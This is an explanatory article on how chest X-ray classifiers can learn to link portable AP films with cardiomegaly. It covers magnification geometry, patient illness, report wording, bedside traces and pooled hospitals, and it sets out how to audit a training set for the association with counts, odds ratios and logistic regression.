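# Portable X-rays as a proxy for an enlarged heart: how acquisition shortcuts enter medical imaging models and how to detect and measure them

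## Chest X-rays, heart size and diagnostic models

Neural networks that diagnose disease from chest X-rays sometimes rely on traces of the imaging procedure as well as the patient's anatomy. In one early case, a network trained on public films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) appeared to raise its score for an enlarged heart in response to the word PORTABLE, which marks a film from a bedside X-ray machine. The blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* describes this effect on a heatmap, an overlay of the image regions that raised or lowered the prediction. It suggests that the effect arises because hospitals X-ray patients at the bedside when they are too ill to travel, and many of those patients have advanced heart disease. But the word appears on a bedside film whatever the size of the heart, so a network that relies on it is not quite doing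 what its developers trained it to do.

### How a chest film is made

An X-ray tube sends a beam through the chest to a detector on the far side. Bone and other dense tissue absorb more of the beam than the air-filled lungs do, so the heart appears pale between the dark lungs in the image. The projection, or view, is the direction in which the beam crosses the chest.

In a posteroanterior (PA) film, the standard view, the beam enters at the back. The patient usually stands in the X-ray room with the chest against the detector, takes a deep breath and holds it. In an anteroposterior (AP) film, the beam enters at the front and the back lies against the detector. Both are frontal films, unlike lateral films, in which the beam crosses from side to side. In their review *AI-based radiodiagnosis using chest X-rays*, Akhter, Singh and Vatsa (2023) list AP as the better choice for sick and intubated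 patients because it can be taken with the patient sitting in bed.

A technician takes a portable film at the bedside with a mobile machine. Sliding a detector behind the back of someone in bed is much easier than turning them to face it, so portable films are nearly always AP. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes a collection of 377,110 images from patients who had visited the emergency department of a Boston hospital. Examinations named "CHEST (PORTABLE AP)" produced 33.5 per cent of the images, and nearly all the others come from examinations that pair a PA film with a lateral one. The same group's companion paper, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019), reports about 123,000 laterals. If the portable examinations produced almost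 only frontal films, as one would expect, they account for roughly half of the frontal films in the collection.

Not all AP films are portable. *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) describes films from a Spanish hospital where mobile examinations were AP, with the patient upright or flat in bed, but notes that AP views are also common in children. A hospital may also take an AP film with its fixed machine when a patient arrives in the X-ray room on a trolley. The distinction matters because AP geometry magnifies any patient's heart, whereas the use of a mobile machine is a clue to how ill the patient is. A dataset that records only "AP" or "PA" does not show which AP patients were too ill to leave their beds.

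### Heart size on a film

Cardiomegaly means an enlarged heart. The usual measure on a chest film is the cardiothoracic ratio (CTR), the widest width of the heart divided by the widest inner width of the chest. A heart 14 cm wide in a chest 30 cm wide gives

$$\text{CTR} = \frac{14}{30} \approx 0.47$$

Truszkiewicz, Poręba and Gać (2021), in *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine*, give the normal range for the ratio as 0.42 to 0.50 and treat anything higher as abnormal. A 16 cm wide heart in a 30 cm wide chest has a ratio of 0.53, so it would count as enlarged. They say radiologists should measure the ratio only on PA films. Even on PA films, the ratio can mislead, because fluid in the sac around the heart widens the shadow much as a large heart does.

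Most training data contain no measurement of heart size. The cardiomegaly label usually comes from a radiologist's written description of the heart, and the radiologist may or may not have measured anything. Radiologists also use information beyond the image itself. Johnson and colleagues explain that radiologists at the Boston hospital could see a short summary of the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and the earlier images.

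### From reports to labels

A network needs tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled X-rays for training, far more than radiologists could label from scratch. Researchers therefore extract labels from the reports radiologists wrote during routine care. Four public datasets appear repeatedly in the literature.

| Dataset | Origin | Size | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | US National Institutes of Health | 112,120 frontal films, 30,805 patients | 14, mined from reports |
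| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | 224,316 films, 65,240 patients | 14, mined from reports |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, 2011–2016 | 377,110 films, 65,379 patients | 14, mined from reports |
| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante, 2009–2017 | 160,868 films, 67,625 patients | Physicians labelled 27% of reports, a text model the rest |

The four datasets are old by the standards of machine learning but remain in use. *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) uses MIMIC-CXR as its main dataset, and *CXR-LLaVA*, a language model that interprets chest X-rays, was developed using all four. New models can therefore learn any link between projection and diagnosis in these datasets.

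Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, describe a typical way of mining labels from radiology reports. Their program searches the summary section of a report for phrases that radiologists had listed, then uses grammatical rules to class each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. For example, "no evidence of pulmonary edema" counts as negative, while "heart size is stable" counts as uncertain, presumably because a heart can be stable and large. If any mention of cardiomegaly is positive, the label is positive. Otherwise, any uncertain mention makes the label uncertain, and negative mentions alone make it negative. If the report does not mention the condition, the label stays blank.

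A film counted as negative for cardiomegaly may be one on which the radiologist wrote nothing about the heart. In the Boston data, Johnson and colleagues count 17.2 per cent of reports as positive for cardiomegaly and only 7.0 per cent as explicitly negative; around seven in ten have no cardiomegaly label. CheXpert's published counts have no category for unlabelled reports. They give 12.3 per cent positive, 3.5 per cent uncertain and 84.2 per cent negative, which adds up to the whole training set, so the unlabelled reports must be among the negatives.

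The mining also introduces errors. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017), which describes the forerunner of the NIH dataset above, checked its method against reports coded by human annotators. Every cardiomegaly label the method assigned was right, but it missed 21 per cent of the cases. In 687 of the Boston reports, which a radiologist labelled by hand, the CheXpert program correctly identified none of the 14 uncertain mentions of cardiomegaly. Both checks compare labels only with reports, and a label can match its report but still be wrong about the film. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) aims to address this discrepancy.

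### Training and testing a classifier

An image classifier is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes in the pixels of a film and puts out, for each condition, a score between 0 and 1. Irvin and colleagues shrank their films to 320 by 320 pixels and fed them in batches of 16 to a standard network called DenseNet121, with one output for each of the 14 labels. For every film and label, the training program computes a loss, which measures how far the score $p$ lies from the label $y$ (1 for positive, 0 for negative):

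$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

With natural logarithms, the loss for a film labeled with cardiomegaly is 0.11 if the network scores it 0.9 and 1.61 if the network scores it 0.2. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection, usually several times.

The loss formula does not refer to the heart. Training will push the network to use the outline of the heart, a printed word or the position of the shoulder blades if doing so lowers the loss.

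Researchers test a trained network on films that they kept out of training. Wang and colleagues split their dataset at random, using 70 per cent for training, 10 per cent for validation (tuning choices during development) and 20 per cent for testing. This kind of test can reveal that a network has memorised its training films, but not that it relies on the word PORTABLE, because the test films come from the same source and have the same mixture of bedside and standing patients. If portable films show cardiomegaly more often in the training set, they will do so in the test set too, and a network that relies on the word will score better on the test. More careful labelling does not solve this problem. Three radiologists labelled the 200 examinations in CheXpert's validation set afresh from the images, but the examinations were still a random sample of the Stanford collection.

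### AUROC

Most studies summarise performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one, with ties counting half. Suppose two films with cardiomegaly score 0.9 and 0.4, and three films without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The diseased film scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a diseased and a healthy film (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

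Published figures for cardiomegaly are similar. Wang and colleagues reached 0.81 with their best network. Irvin and colleagues got between 0.83 and 0.85 on the 200 examinations, depending on how they treated the uncertain labels.

A model can reach an AUROC well above 0.5 with no information about the heart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 films with cardiomegaly are portable, as are 30 of 100 films without it, and that a model scores every portable film 1 and every other film 0. There are 10,000 ways to pair a film with cardiomegaly and a film without it. The film with cardiomegaly scores higher in 60 × 70 = 4,200 pairs, and the two films tie in 60 × 30 + 40 × 70 = 4,600. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (4,200 + 2,300) / 10,000 = 0.65. Among the portable films alone it would be 0.5, because every pair would tie.

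### Association, encoding and use

In that example, the portable film is a proxy for cardiomegaly, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the data without being a sign of the disease. A model takes an acquisition shortcut when it uses how the image was made to predict a diagnosis, either in place of the disease signs or in addition to them. Showing that a model uses a proxy as a shortcut takes more evidence than people often suppose, because they tend to confuse three different claims.

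One claim is that cardiomegaly is more common among the portable films in a dataset than among the others. A table of counts is enough to check this, without a model, if the data record which films were portable. The NIH dataset does not, so *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* could not fully assess the association behind the PORTABLE heatmap.

A further claim is that the model encodes the projection, meaning that its internal activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) hold enough information to tell an AP film from a PA film. The films do contain this information. Bustos and colleagues list landmarks by which radiologists recognise a PA film, such as air in the stomach and shoulder blades that lie clear of the lungs. Printed text is another source. The software that removed names and dates from the Boston films was designed to leave technical annotations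 in place, and reviewers later found "MICU" (medical intensive care unit) in the pixels. The networks in the blog post identified a film's hospital system and department almost perfectly, so networks can pick up this kind of information, but that does not establish whether a given cardiomegaly model holds it or whether the model's score depends on it.

The main question about an acquisition shortcut is whether the model uses the projection, meaning that its cardiomegaly score would change if the signs of the projection changed and the heart stayed the same. A network can encode the projection without using it, because some of the information it carries may have no effect on a particular output. An association between projection and cardiomegaly in the training data does not guarantee use either. The association can help the network predict the label, but how much it helps depends on how well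 the network already predicts cardiomegaly from the heart itself.

Testing a model at a new hospital can reveal that it relies on a shortcut, but not dependably. The blog post's author and collaborators trained a pneumonia model on pooled films from two hospital systems with very different rates of the disease. The model learned to identify the hospital system, which improved its score, but the advantage disappeared on films from elsewhere. Reliance on the word PORTABLE is harder to detect this way. Clinicians in every hospital order portable films for patients too sick to get out of bed, so a model that uses the word might keep much of its AUROC at a new hospital.

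## Tracing why portable films and cardiomegaly go together

Cardiomegaly can be more common on a dataset's portable films for several reasons. The AP beam widens the heart's shadow. Heart disease puts people in hospital beds, where technicians X-ray them with mobile machines. Radiologists may describe a heart differently when they know the film is AP. Researchers may also have pooled hospitals that differ in how often they use portable films and how many of their patients have large hearts. Bedside care leaves visible traces on a film, such as tubes and printed words, and a network can pick up the association from these traces even though they do not create it.

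To correct a model, one needs to know which of these mechanisms is involved, because fixing one can leave the others in place. For example, rescaling the heart's shadow does not change the fact that bedside patients are sicker.

A causal diagram helps to distinguish the mechanisms. An arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second. In the simplest diagram for a chest film, the true size of the heart affects the width of its shadow, the shadow affects what the radiologist writes, and the report determines the label. If these were the only arrows, the projection would be unrelated to cardiomegaly. Each mechanism adds arrows to this diagram.

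### The geometry of the beam

X-rays spread out from a small source, so every object in their path casts a shadow wider than itself. Suppose an object of width $w$ lies at a distance $s$ from the source, and its shadow has width $W$ on a detector at distance $D$. The two rays that graze the edges of the object form a small triangle that ends at the object and a larger one, of the same shape, that ends at the detector. The widths are therefore in proportion to the distances, and the magnification is

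$$M = \frac{W}{w} = \frac{D}{s} = \frac{\text{source-to-detector distance}}{\text{source-to-object distance}}$$

The heart lies towards the front of the chest, so it might be 8 cm from the detector on a PA film and 16 cm on an AP film. With the source 180 cm from the detector, the magnification on the PA film is 180/172, or about 1.05. Bedside films tend to have a shorter source distance, and at 100 cm the magnification on the AP film is 100/84, or about 1.19. With these illustrative distances, a heart 13 cm wide casts a shadow 13.6 cm wide on the PA film and 15.5 cm wide on the AP film.

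The cardiothoracic ratio rises by much less than the heart's shadow, because the beam magnifies the chest too. If the widest part of the chest wall is 12 cm from the detector in both positions, its magnification is 180/168 (1.07) on the PA film and 100/88 (1.14) on the AP film. Writing $d$ for the distance of each structure from the detector,

$$\text{CTR on film} = \text{true ratio} \times \frac{D - d_{\text{chest}}}{D - d_{\text{heart}}}$$

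The last fraction is 168/172 = 0.977 for the PA film and 88/84 = 1.048 for the AP film. The AP ratio is therefore about 7 per cent higher. A patient with a ratio of 0.48 on a PA film would have about 0.515 on an AP film, which is above the usual threshold of 0.50 even though the heart has not changed.

Most of that rise comes from turning the patient round. An AP film of the same patient at 180 cm would give a ratio of about 0.503, and moving the source in to 100 cm adds the rest. But on a PA film, moving the source closer lowers the ratio slightly, because the heart is nearer to the detector than the widest part of the chest wall is and so is magnified less.

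In the causal diagram, geometry adds an arrow from the projection to the width of the shadow.

### Posture and breath

Bedside patients often lie down and cannot take or hold a full breath, which widens the heart's shadow further. When someone breathes out, the diaphragm rises and tips the heart into a more horizontal position, while the chest narrows. *Changes in Cross-Sectional Area and Transverse Diameter of the Heart* (Tomita, Yamashiro and colleagues, 2015) measured the effect in 43 patients who had computed tomography (CT) scans after breathing in and after breathing out. On breathing out, the average heart width rose from 11.6 to 12.1 cm, the chest width fell from 26.2 to 25.0 cm, and the ratio of heart width to chest width rose from 0.443 to 0.488.

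CT reconstructs slices of the body, so the rise of 0.045 was not caused by the projection of a chest film. It is larger than the 0.035 in the worked example above. A shallow breath would presumably raise the ratio less than breathing out fully. But many of the patients had lung diseases that limit how much air a person can breathe out, so the ratio might change more in other people.

The most useful comparison of actual films is in *The Usefulness of Magnification of the Heart Shadow in Chest Radiography* by Park, Lee and colleagues (2010). They X-rayed each of 50 hospital patients without chest symptoms in four ways. The average cardiothoracic ratio was 0.48 on standing PA films at 180 cm, 0.49 on sitting AP films at 180 cm, 0.50 on sitting AP films at 100 cm, and 0.52 when the patients lay on their backs at 100 cm. Lying down added about as much as switching from PA to AP and shortening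 the distance combined, though this split is rough because the averages are rounded to two decimals.

The averages in that study are more trustworthy than the spreads. For the ten patients in their twenties, the reported standard deviation is 0.01 and the range is 0.35 to 0.55, which cannot both be correct. The researchers also warn that they could not rule out subjective error in the measurements.

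An older and larger study found a bigger difference. In *Comparative study in cardiac measurement between standard PA and supine AP views of the chest*, Seoghee Park and colleagues (1980) took both films of 165 healthy Korean adults. The adults stood for the PA film, with the source at 72 inches, and lay on their backs for the AP film, with the source at 40 inches. The chest shadow was 6 per cent wider on the AP film in men and 8 per cent wider in women, close to the 6 per cent in the worked example. The heart shadow was 22 per cent wider in men and 19 per cent wider in women, compared with 14 per cent in the example. Posture and breath probably account for much of the excess.

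A 1979 comparison by Chung and colleagues is consistent with this. According to Joo, Lim and colleagues (2017), in *Rate of Transformation and Normal Range about Cardiac Size and Cardiothoracic Ratio*, Chung's group kept the source at 180 cm for both views. On average, the heart shadow was 8 per cent wider on the AP films than on the PA films, and the chest shadow was 3 per cent narrower. Geometry alone would have left the chest shadow about the same width.

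| AP film compared with a standing PA film | Source | CTR on PA | CTR on AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting, 180 cm | Park and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Sitting, 100 cm | Park and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Lying, 100 cm | Park and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Lying, 180 cm | Chung, quoted by Joo and colleagues | 0.437 | 0.482 |
| Lying, 40 inches, men | Seoghee Park and colleagues | 0.430 | 0.490 |
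| Lying, 40 inches, women | Seoghee Park and colleagues | 0.444 | 0.497 |

Joo and colleagues also published their own figures, from about 1,020 men, but these are weaker evidence than they appear. They give a ratio of 0.440 on PA films and 0.518 on "AP" images. The AP images are actually scout views, the flat preview pictures that a CT scanner takes, for which patients raise their arms above their heads. To check that a scout view resembles an AP film, the researchers compared one of each, both taken of the same member of their team. The averages they report for separate age groups also do not match the overall ratios. Weighted by the number of men in each group, those averages come to 0.452 and 0.506, a gap of about 0.05 instead of 0.08.

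Together, the film studies suggest that taking an AP film with the patient lying down raises the ratio by about 0.04 to 0.06 in people with healthy hearts. The rise could be larger or smaller at the bedside. Park and colleagues sat their patients upright and kept the detector parallel to the tube, which they note technicians often cannot do on a ward.

### How well the ratio tracks the heart

The ratio is a poor guide to heart size even on PA films, so a radiologist can't reliably correct for a shift of 0.05 by subtracting it. Simkus, Gutierrez Gimeno and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of cardiothoracic ratio derived from chest radiographs*, compared the ratio with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which measures heart volume directly. Each of their 309 patients had a PA film and a cardiac MRI scan within a month of each other.

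The correlation between the ratio and total heart volume, adjusted for body size, was 0.41, and it was weaker for every individual chamber. With a cut-off of 0.51, the ratio identified 79 of the 148 patients with an enlarged left ventricle and wrongly flagged 36 of the 161 without one. Two radiologists who measured the same films agreed closely, so careless measurement was not the reason. A ratio of two widths leaves out a lot about a three-dimensional organ, which can grow backwards or rotate as it grows.

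Simkus and colleagues conclude that a ratio above 0.55 usually indicates real enlargement and one below 0.45 a normal heart, but that doctors should not base decisions on values in between. The AP shift matters most in this middle range. It raises the ratio from 0.43 to 0.49 for a healthy man in the 1980 study, and from 0.48 to 0.52 for a typical patient in the 2010 study.

Simkus and colleagues left out AP films, so their results do not show how much worse the ratio performs at the bedside. Truszkiewicz and colleagues describe a London study of emergency patients in which the ratio on AP films did not correlate with poor function of either ventricle. This result is discouraging, but a heart can be large and still pump well.

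Bustos and colleagues, who created PadChest, warn that a model may wrongly predict cardiomegaly on an AP film when only the projection makes the heart look enlarged. They reason that PA and lateral films make up most of a typical collection, so a model may be trained on too few AP films to learn what a normal heart looks like on one. They offer this as an illustration and did not test it.

The model in their warning fails because it takes too little account of the projection. It applies the standard it learned from PA films to any wide shadow. A model that raises its score because the film is marked PORTABLE has the opposite fault. Both faults would produce false alarms on bedside films, but covering the word would help only with the second.

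### Illness

Even without magnification, portable films would probably show more large hearts because of which patients get them. Heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs, often enlarges the heart. It can also cause fluid to collect in the lungs, and a patient who is badly short of breath may be unable to stand at a detector. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, where the patient's condition both determines the choice of procedure and affects the outcome under study.

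In the causal diagram, one arrow runs from illness to the projection and another from illness to the true size of the heart. The projection and the label are therefore correlated even if neither affects the other.

CT scans offer evidence for the arrow to heart size because they avoid the magnification of an AP film. *A study on computed tomography cardiothoracic ratio* (2023) covers 444 patients at an emergency department in Seoul who had a chest CT and a heart ultrasound within 24 hours. The median cardiothoracic ratio was 0.60 in the 83 patients whose left ventricle pumped out less than half of its blood with each beat and 0.54 in the rest, so even patients whose hearts pumped normally were typically above 0.50.

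These patients were not typical hospital patients. Their average age was 78, and a doctor had ordered a heart scan for each of them, most often to rule out heart failure. They also lay down for the CT, and some may have been too breathless to fill their lungs, so posture and breath could account for part of the width. The study does not record who had a portable film, so the causal link from illness to projection rests on ordinary clinical practice. At the PadChest hospital, for instance, technicians used mobile machines for patients who could not stand.

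Chest film datasets rarely contain enough information to separate the effects of illness from those of projection geometry. Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, analysed 112,104 films from the NIH collection and found that cardiomegaly labels were modestly more common on AP films (odds ratio 1.19 after adjusting for age and sex). He attributes the excess more to magnification than to any real difference in heart size. But the NIH data include neither a measure of how ill the patients were nor an independent measure of heart size, so they are compatible with either explanation, and Yayan acknowledges that confounding by indication may remain.

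Age may play a similar role, because the cardiothoracic ratio rises with it. The ratio averaged 0.45 for patients in their twenties and 0.54 for those in their sixties on the PA films that Park and colleagues took. If older patients also have more bedside films, age alone will produce some association between bedside films and cardiomegaly. Age probably explains little of the association in the NIH data, where the average age was 46 for AP films and 47 for PA films. In a collection with many small children, age could even have the opposite effect, since children often have AP films for reasons unrelated to heart disease.

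Long hospital stays make the confounding stronger. A patient in intensive care may have many portable films in a few weeks, all showing the same large heart, while a healthy outpatient has one PA film. Counting films instead of patients gives the intensive-care patient far more weight.

### The wording of reports

According to Bustos and colleagues, a radiologist's first task when reading a film is to identify the projection. A radiologist who knows that a film is AP can allow for the magnification. Some might decide that a wide shadow is within normal limits and leave it out of the report. Others might write that the heart "appears enlarged, possibly accentuated by technique", or just call it enlarged. The projection therefore affects the report directly, as well as through the shadow.

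Text mining then turns the wording into a label. The CheXpert program can class a mention as uncertain, and whoever trains the network must decide how to treat those mentions. That decision can change the association between projection and cardiomegaly, even when the reports stay the same.

In an invented example, radiologists read 100 portable films and 100 PA films. On the portable films, they call 15 hearts enlarged and hedge about another 15. On the PA films, they call 18 enlarged and hedge about 2.

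| Treatment of hedged reports | Portable films labelled positive | PA films labelled positive |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as positive | 30% | 20% |
| Count them as negative | 15% | 18% |
| Leave them out | 17.6% | 18.4% |

A network trained on the first version could lower its loss by raising its cardiomegaly score for portable films. With the second version, lowering the score slightly would reduce the loss, and with the third, neither change would help much.

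It is less clear how often radiologists hedge in this way. Yayan points out that reporting habits may differ between AP and PA films and distort the labels, but he worked from the finished labels and could not measure the effect. Cardiomegaly had the weakest association with AP films of the five findings he examined, even though it is the one that magnification directly affects. Discounting by radiologists might help explain this, but that is only a guess, since the illnesses that lead to bedside films may affect the lungs more than the heart.

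The labelling program can also miss hedged wording, as it did with hedges about cardiomegaly in the hand-labelled Boston reports, so a careful policy for uncertain labels may never affect the sentences it was meant for.

Illness also affects the report directly, because radiologists often know something about the patient, as those in Boston did. A radiologist who reads "heart failure" before looking at a borderline heart shadow may be more likely to call it enlarged, and a patient with heart failure is more likely than most to be in bed and so to have a portable film.

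Researchers can label films without relying on the radiologist's wording by computing the cardiothoracic ratio from the image, but the labels then carry the full effect of magnification because no one discounts it. *Comparative Evaluation of Feature Selection Strategies for ICU Mortality Prediction* reports this calculation for portable films from intensive care. The researchers took a ratio above 0.50 as a sign of cardiomegaly, but they acknowledged that magnification might affect the values and did not treat them as definitive diagnoses.

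### Traces of bedside care

A network can exploit the association between projection and cardiomegaly only if something in the image gives the projection away, and plenty does.

Some of the clues are anatomical. *Chest Radiography Pearls in Select Adult Congenital Heart Disease* notes that the shoulder blades overlap the upper lungs on an AP film. A rib count shows how well the patient breathed in, and according to the same article, at least ten of the ribs at the back are visible through the lungs after a good breath. Fluid around the lungs can also reveal posture. Bustos and colleagues explain that it forms a curved upper edge when the patient stands but spreads into a diffuse haze when the patient lies down.

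Other clues come from the room and the equipment. A technician may add the word PORTABLE or a marker for the patient's left or right side, and the markers may differ between machines. Framing may be less regular at the bedside, where the patient and the detector are harder to line up. Breathing tubes, catheters and heart monitor leads often cross the image. Bustos and colleagues list tubes, catheters, patient position and image quality among the confounding factors that models learn to exploit.

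These clues have different causes, which matters for anyone trying to remove them. The position of the shoulder blades depends on the projection and the patient's posture, and the printed word PORTABLE depends on the machine. A breathing tube is there because the patient is ill, so it could help a network predict cardiomegaly even in a set of only portable films, where the printed word would be useless. A pacemaker wire is even more closely tied to the diagnosis, since doctors fit pacemakers to treat heart conditions.

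In the causal diagram, arrows run from both projection and illness to these traces, but no arrow is needed from the traces to the label. Erasing the word PORTABLE from every film would not change the cardiomegaly labels, and the network could still use the shoulder blades and tubes as cues.

### Pooled hospitals

Combining collections can create an association that exists in none of them. Suppose hospital A contributes 1,000 films, 800 of them portable, and 30 per cent of both its portable and its non-portable films show cardiomegaly. Hospital B also contributes 1,000 films, 200 of them portable, and 10 per cent of each type show cardiomegaly.

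In the pooled data, 260 of the 1,000 portable films show cardiomegaly (26 per cent), 240 from hospital A and 20 from hospital B. Of the 1,000 other films, 140 show it (14 per cent), 60 from hospital A and 80 from hospital B. Pooling makes cardiomegaly almost twice as common on portable films, although within each hospital it is equally common on both types of film.

The hospital is a common cause here, with arrows to both the projection and the true size of the heart. It can also have an arrow to the report or the label, because departments phrase their reports differently and datasets are labelled by different methods. The reports in PadChest, for example, are in Spanish. A model developed on all four public collections, as CXR-LLaVA was, inherits these differences along with any differences between the patients.

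A network trained on pooled data may also recognise the hospital and use that directly, as the pneumonia model described earlier did. The portable film is then one of several clues to where the patient was treated. Pooling can also occur within a single hospital, because an intensive care unit and an outpatient clinic differ in much the same way as hospitals A and B. The effect of pooling within a hospital is hard to distinguish from confounding by indication.

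### Separating the mechanisms

The full diagram has several paths from the projection to the label, and a different measure interrupts each of them.

| Mechanism | Arrows it adds | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry, posture and breath | Projection to shadow | Correct the heart's apparent width for the view |
| Illness | Illness to projection; illness to heart size | Compare patients who are equally ill |
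| Wording of reports | Projection to report; illness to report | Take labels from MRI or ultrasound |
| Traces of bedside care | Projection to traces; illness to traces | Mask the traces, which hides the clue but leaves the association |
| Pooled hospitals | Hospital to projection, heart size and report | Compare films within each hospital |

Paired films can separate some of these mechanisms. If the same patient has a PA film and an AP film on the same day, the illness, the heart and the hospital are the same for both. Any systematic difference between the labels must then come from the image or from the way radiologists describe it. Yayan calls paired films the ideal design for this, but had none in his data. Paired films would also come from an unusual group, because a patient well enough to stand for the PA film seldom needs a portable one.

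If a dataset distinguishes portable films from AP films made with a fixed machine, comparing the two is easier and requires no clinical records. Both have the AP geometry, so if magnification explained the whole association, cardiomegaly should be about equally common on both. A clear excess on the portable films would suggest that illness is contributing. The comparison is imperfect because a fixed machine may allow a longer source distance and a more upright patient.

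The overall strength of the association doesn't reliably show how strong any one mechanism is, because some mechanisms can offset others. Magnification and illness both increase reported cardiomegaly on portable films, while radiologists who discount heart size on AP films reduce it. A dataset could therefore show almost no association even if all three effects were strong. If a hospital then changed its reporting habits, the association could appear without any change in its patients or machines.

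## Auditing a training set for the association

An auditor can examine the training data before any work on the model, using little more than a table of films. The auditor recovers the projection of every film, counts cardiomegaly labels on AP and PA films, adjusts the comparison for age and sex, and calculates the AUROC for predicting the label from projection alone. The auditor can then compare this AUROC with that of a trained model.

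### Recovering the projection

Hospitals store X-rays in a format called DICOM, which attaches fields to each image, such as the manufacturer of the machine, the exposure time and the view. Departments fill in these fields unevenly. Bustos and colleagues had to search free text in four fields to sort the PadChest images into six groups: PA, lateral, AP upright, AP lying down, children's films and rib views.

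The NIH metadata record only whether a film is AP or PA, so an audit of that dataset can measure the association of cardiomegaly with AP films but not with portable films.

The Boston collection records each film's view and examination name, but descriptions of it can still confuse AP films with portable ones. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes 60.5 per cent of its 230,697 frontal films as portable AP. That is about 139,600 films, but examinations named "CHEST (PORTABLE AP)" produced only about 126,000 images. Some portable films may have other examination names, but the percentage probably counts every AP film as portable.

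In PadChest, 20,367 images had no projection in their DICOM fields. Bustos and colleagues labelled them with a classifier that other developers had trained to recognise the projection from the image. It assigned only PA or lateral labels to these images, so any AP film among them is mislabelled in the dataset.

The harm depends on how many AP films were listed as PA. If the 20,367 images had the same mix as the rest, about 2,700 were AP, which is less than 3 per cent of the 96,010 films listed as PA. The number could be much larger if the metadata is missing for a reason, such as an old mobile machine that did not record the view. Random errors of this sort weaken an association but do not create one. If 10,000 AP films were listed as PA, and cardiomegaly appears on 20 per cent of AP films and 8 per cent of true PA films, the apparent PA rate would be 9.2 per cent. The gap between the projections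 would then shrink from 12 points to just under 11.

A view classifier can also create an association if its mistakes depend on the disease. This can happen because a wide heart shadow suggests that a film is AP. In a set of 10,000 AP and 10,000 PA films, with cardiomegaly on 1,000 of each, view and disease are unrelated. If a classifier labels 100 of the PA films with cardiomegaly as AP and makes no other errors, the "AP" group will have 1,100 films with cardiomegaly and the "PA" group 900, with 9,000 films without it in each. This false association is about as strong as the real one in the NIH data.

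PadChest's MethodProjection field records whether each projection label came from the DICOM data or from the classifier, so an auditor can repeat the count without the images the classifier labeled. Bustos and colleagues warn against training another view classifier on those images, since it would learn the first one's mistakes.

### Counting disease by projection

The auditor counts AP and PA films with and without cardiomegaly in a four-cell table. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which films to count as negative. Based on counts from Johnson and colleagues, the cardiomegaly rate in the Boston data is 17 per cent if reports that do not mention the heart count as negative, but 71 per cent if the auditor keeps only definite positives and negatives, as Kim and colleagues did.

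The treatment of reports that don't mention heart size can change the association as well as the rate. In a hypothetical set of 100 portable films, radiologists call 20 hearts enlarged and 5 normal, and don't mention the other 75. In 100 PA films, they call 15 enlarged and 15 normal, and don't mention 70. If unmentioned hearts count as negative, the rates of enlargement are 20 per cent for portable films and 15 per cent for PA films. If they are excluded, the rates are 80 and 50 per cent. The audit should follow the rule the model's developers used in training, because that rule determines the association in the data the network learns from.

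Which reports get no cardiomegaly label also depends on the labelling program. Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification*, compared the CheXpert program with CheXbert, a later labeller based on a language model. The two disagreed about cardiomegaly in 39.1 per cent of the Boston examinations. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because nearly all the disagreements must involve reports that CheXpert left blank. CheXpert gave a cardiomegaly label of any sort to about 27 per cent of reports, and the two programs agreed on a label in about 24 per cent. Still, an auditor who drops blank reports would get very different tables from the two programs.

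Counting films rather than patients gives more weight to patients with long hospital stays. Kim and colleagues calculated associations between findings and patient characteristics, such as heart failure, using all films equally, one random film per patient, and all films with each weighted by one over the number that patient had. The weighted count ranked the characteristics almost exactly as the plain count did (rank correlation 0.96), while the random film agreed less closely (0.76). For projection, weighting seems the better default, because a patient may have films of both projections and a single random film discards that comparison.

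### Adjusting for age and sex

Auditors usually express the association as an odds ratio. The odds of cardiomegaly are the number of films with it divided by the number without it. If 20 of 100 AP films and 10 of 100 PA films show cardiomegaly, the odds are 20/80 = 0.25 for AP films and 10/90 ≈ 0.11 for PA films. Dividing the AP odds by the PA odds gives an odds ratio of 2.25. An odds ratio of 1 means no association.

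Age alone can raise the odds ratio for cardiomegaly in AP versus PA films above 1. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) gives cardiomegaly rates in MIMIC-CXR of 15.3 per cent for patients under 60 and 24.0 per cent for older patients. If 70 per cent of AP films but only 45 per cent of PA films came from the older group, and projection made no difference to the rate within either age group, the overall rates would be 21.4 per cent for AP and 19.2 per cent for PA, an odds ratio of 1.14.

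The usual remedy is logistic regression, which fits the log of the odds as a sum of contributions:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{AP} + \beta_2\,\text{age} + \beta_3\,\text{male}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the label, and AP and male are 1 or 0. The adjusted odds ratio for projection, $e^{\beta_1}$, compares AP with PA films from patients of the same age and sex. A straight line for age may fit badly if the dataset includes small children, so it is worth repeating the analysis in adults only.

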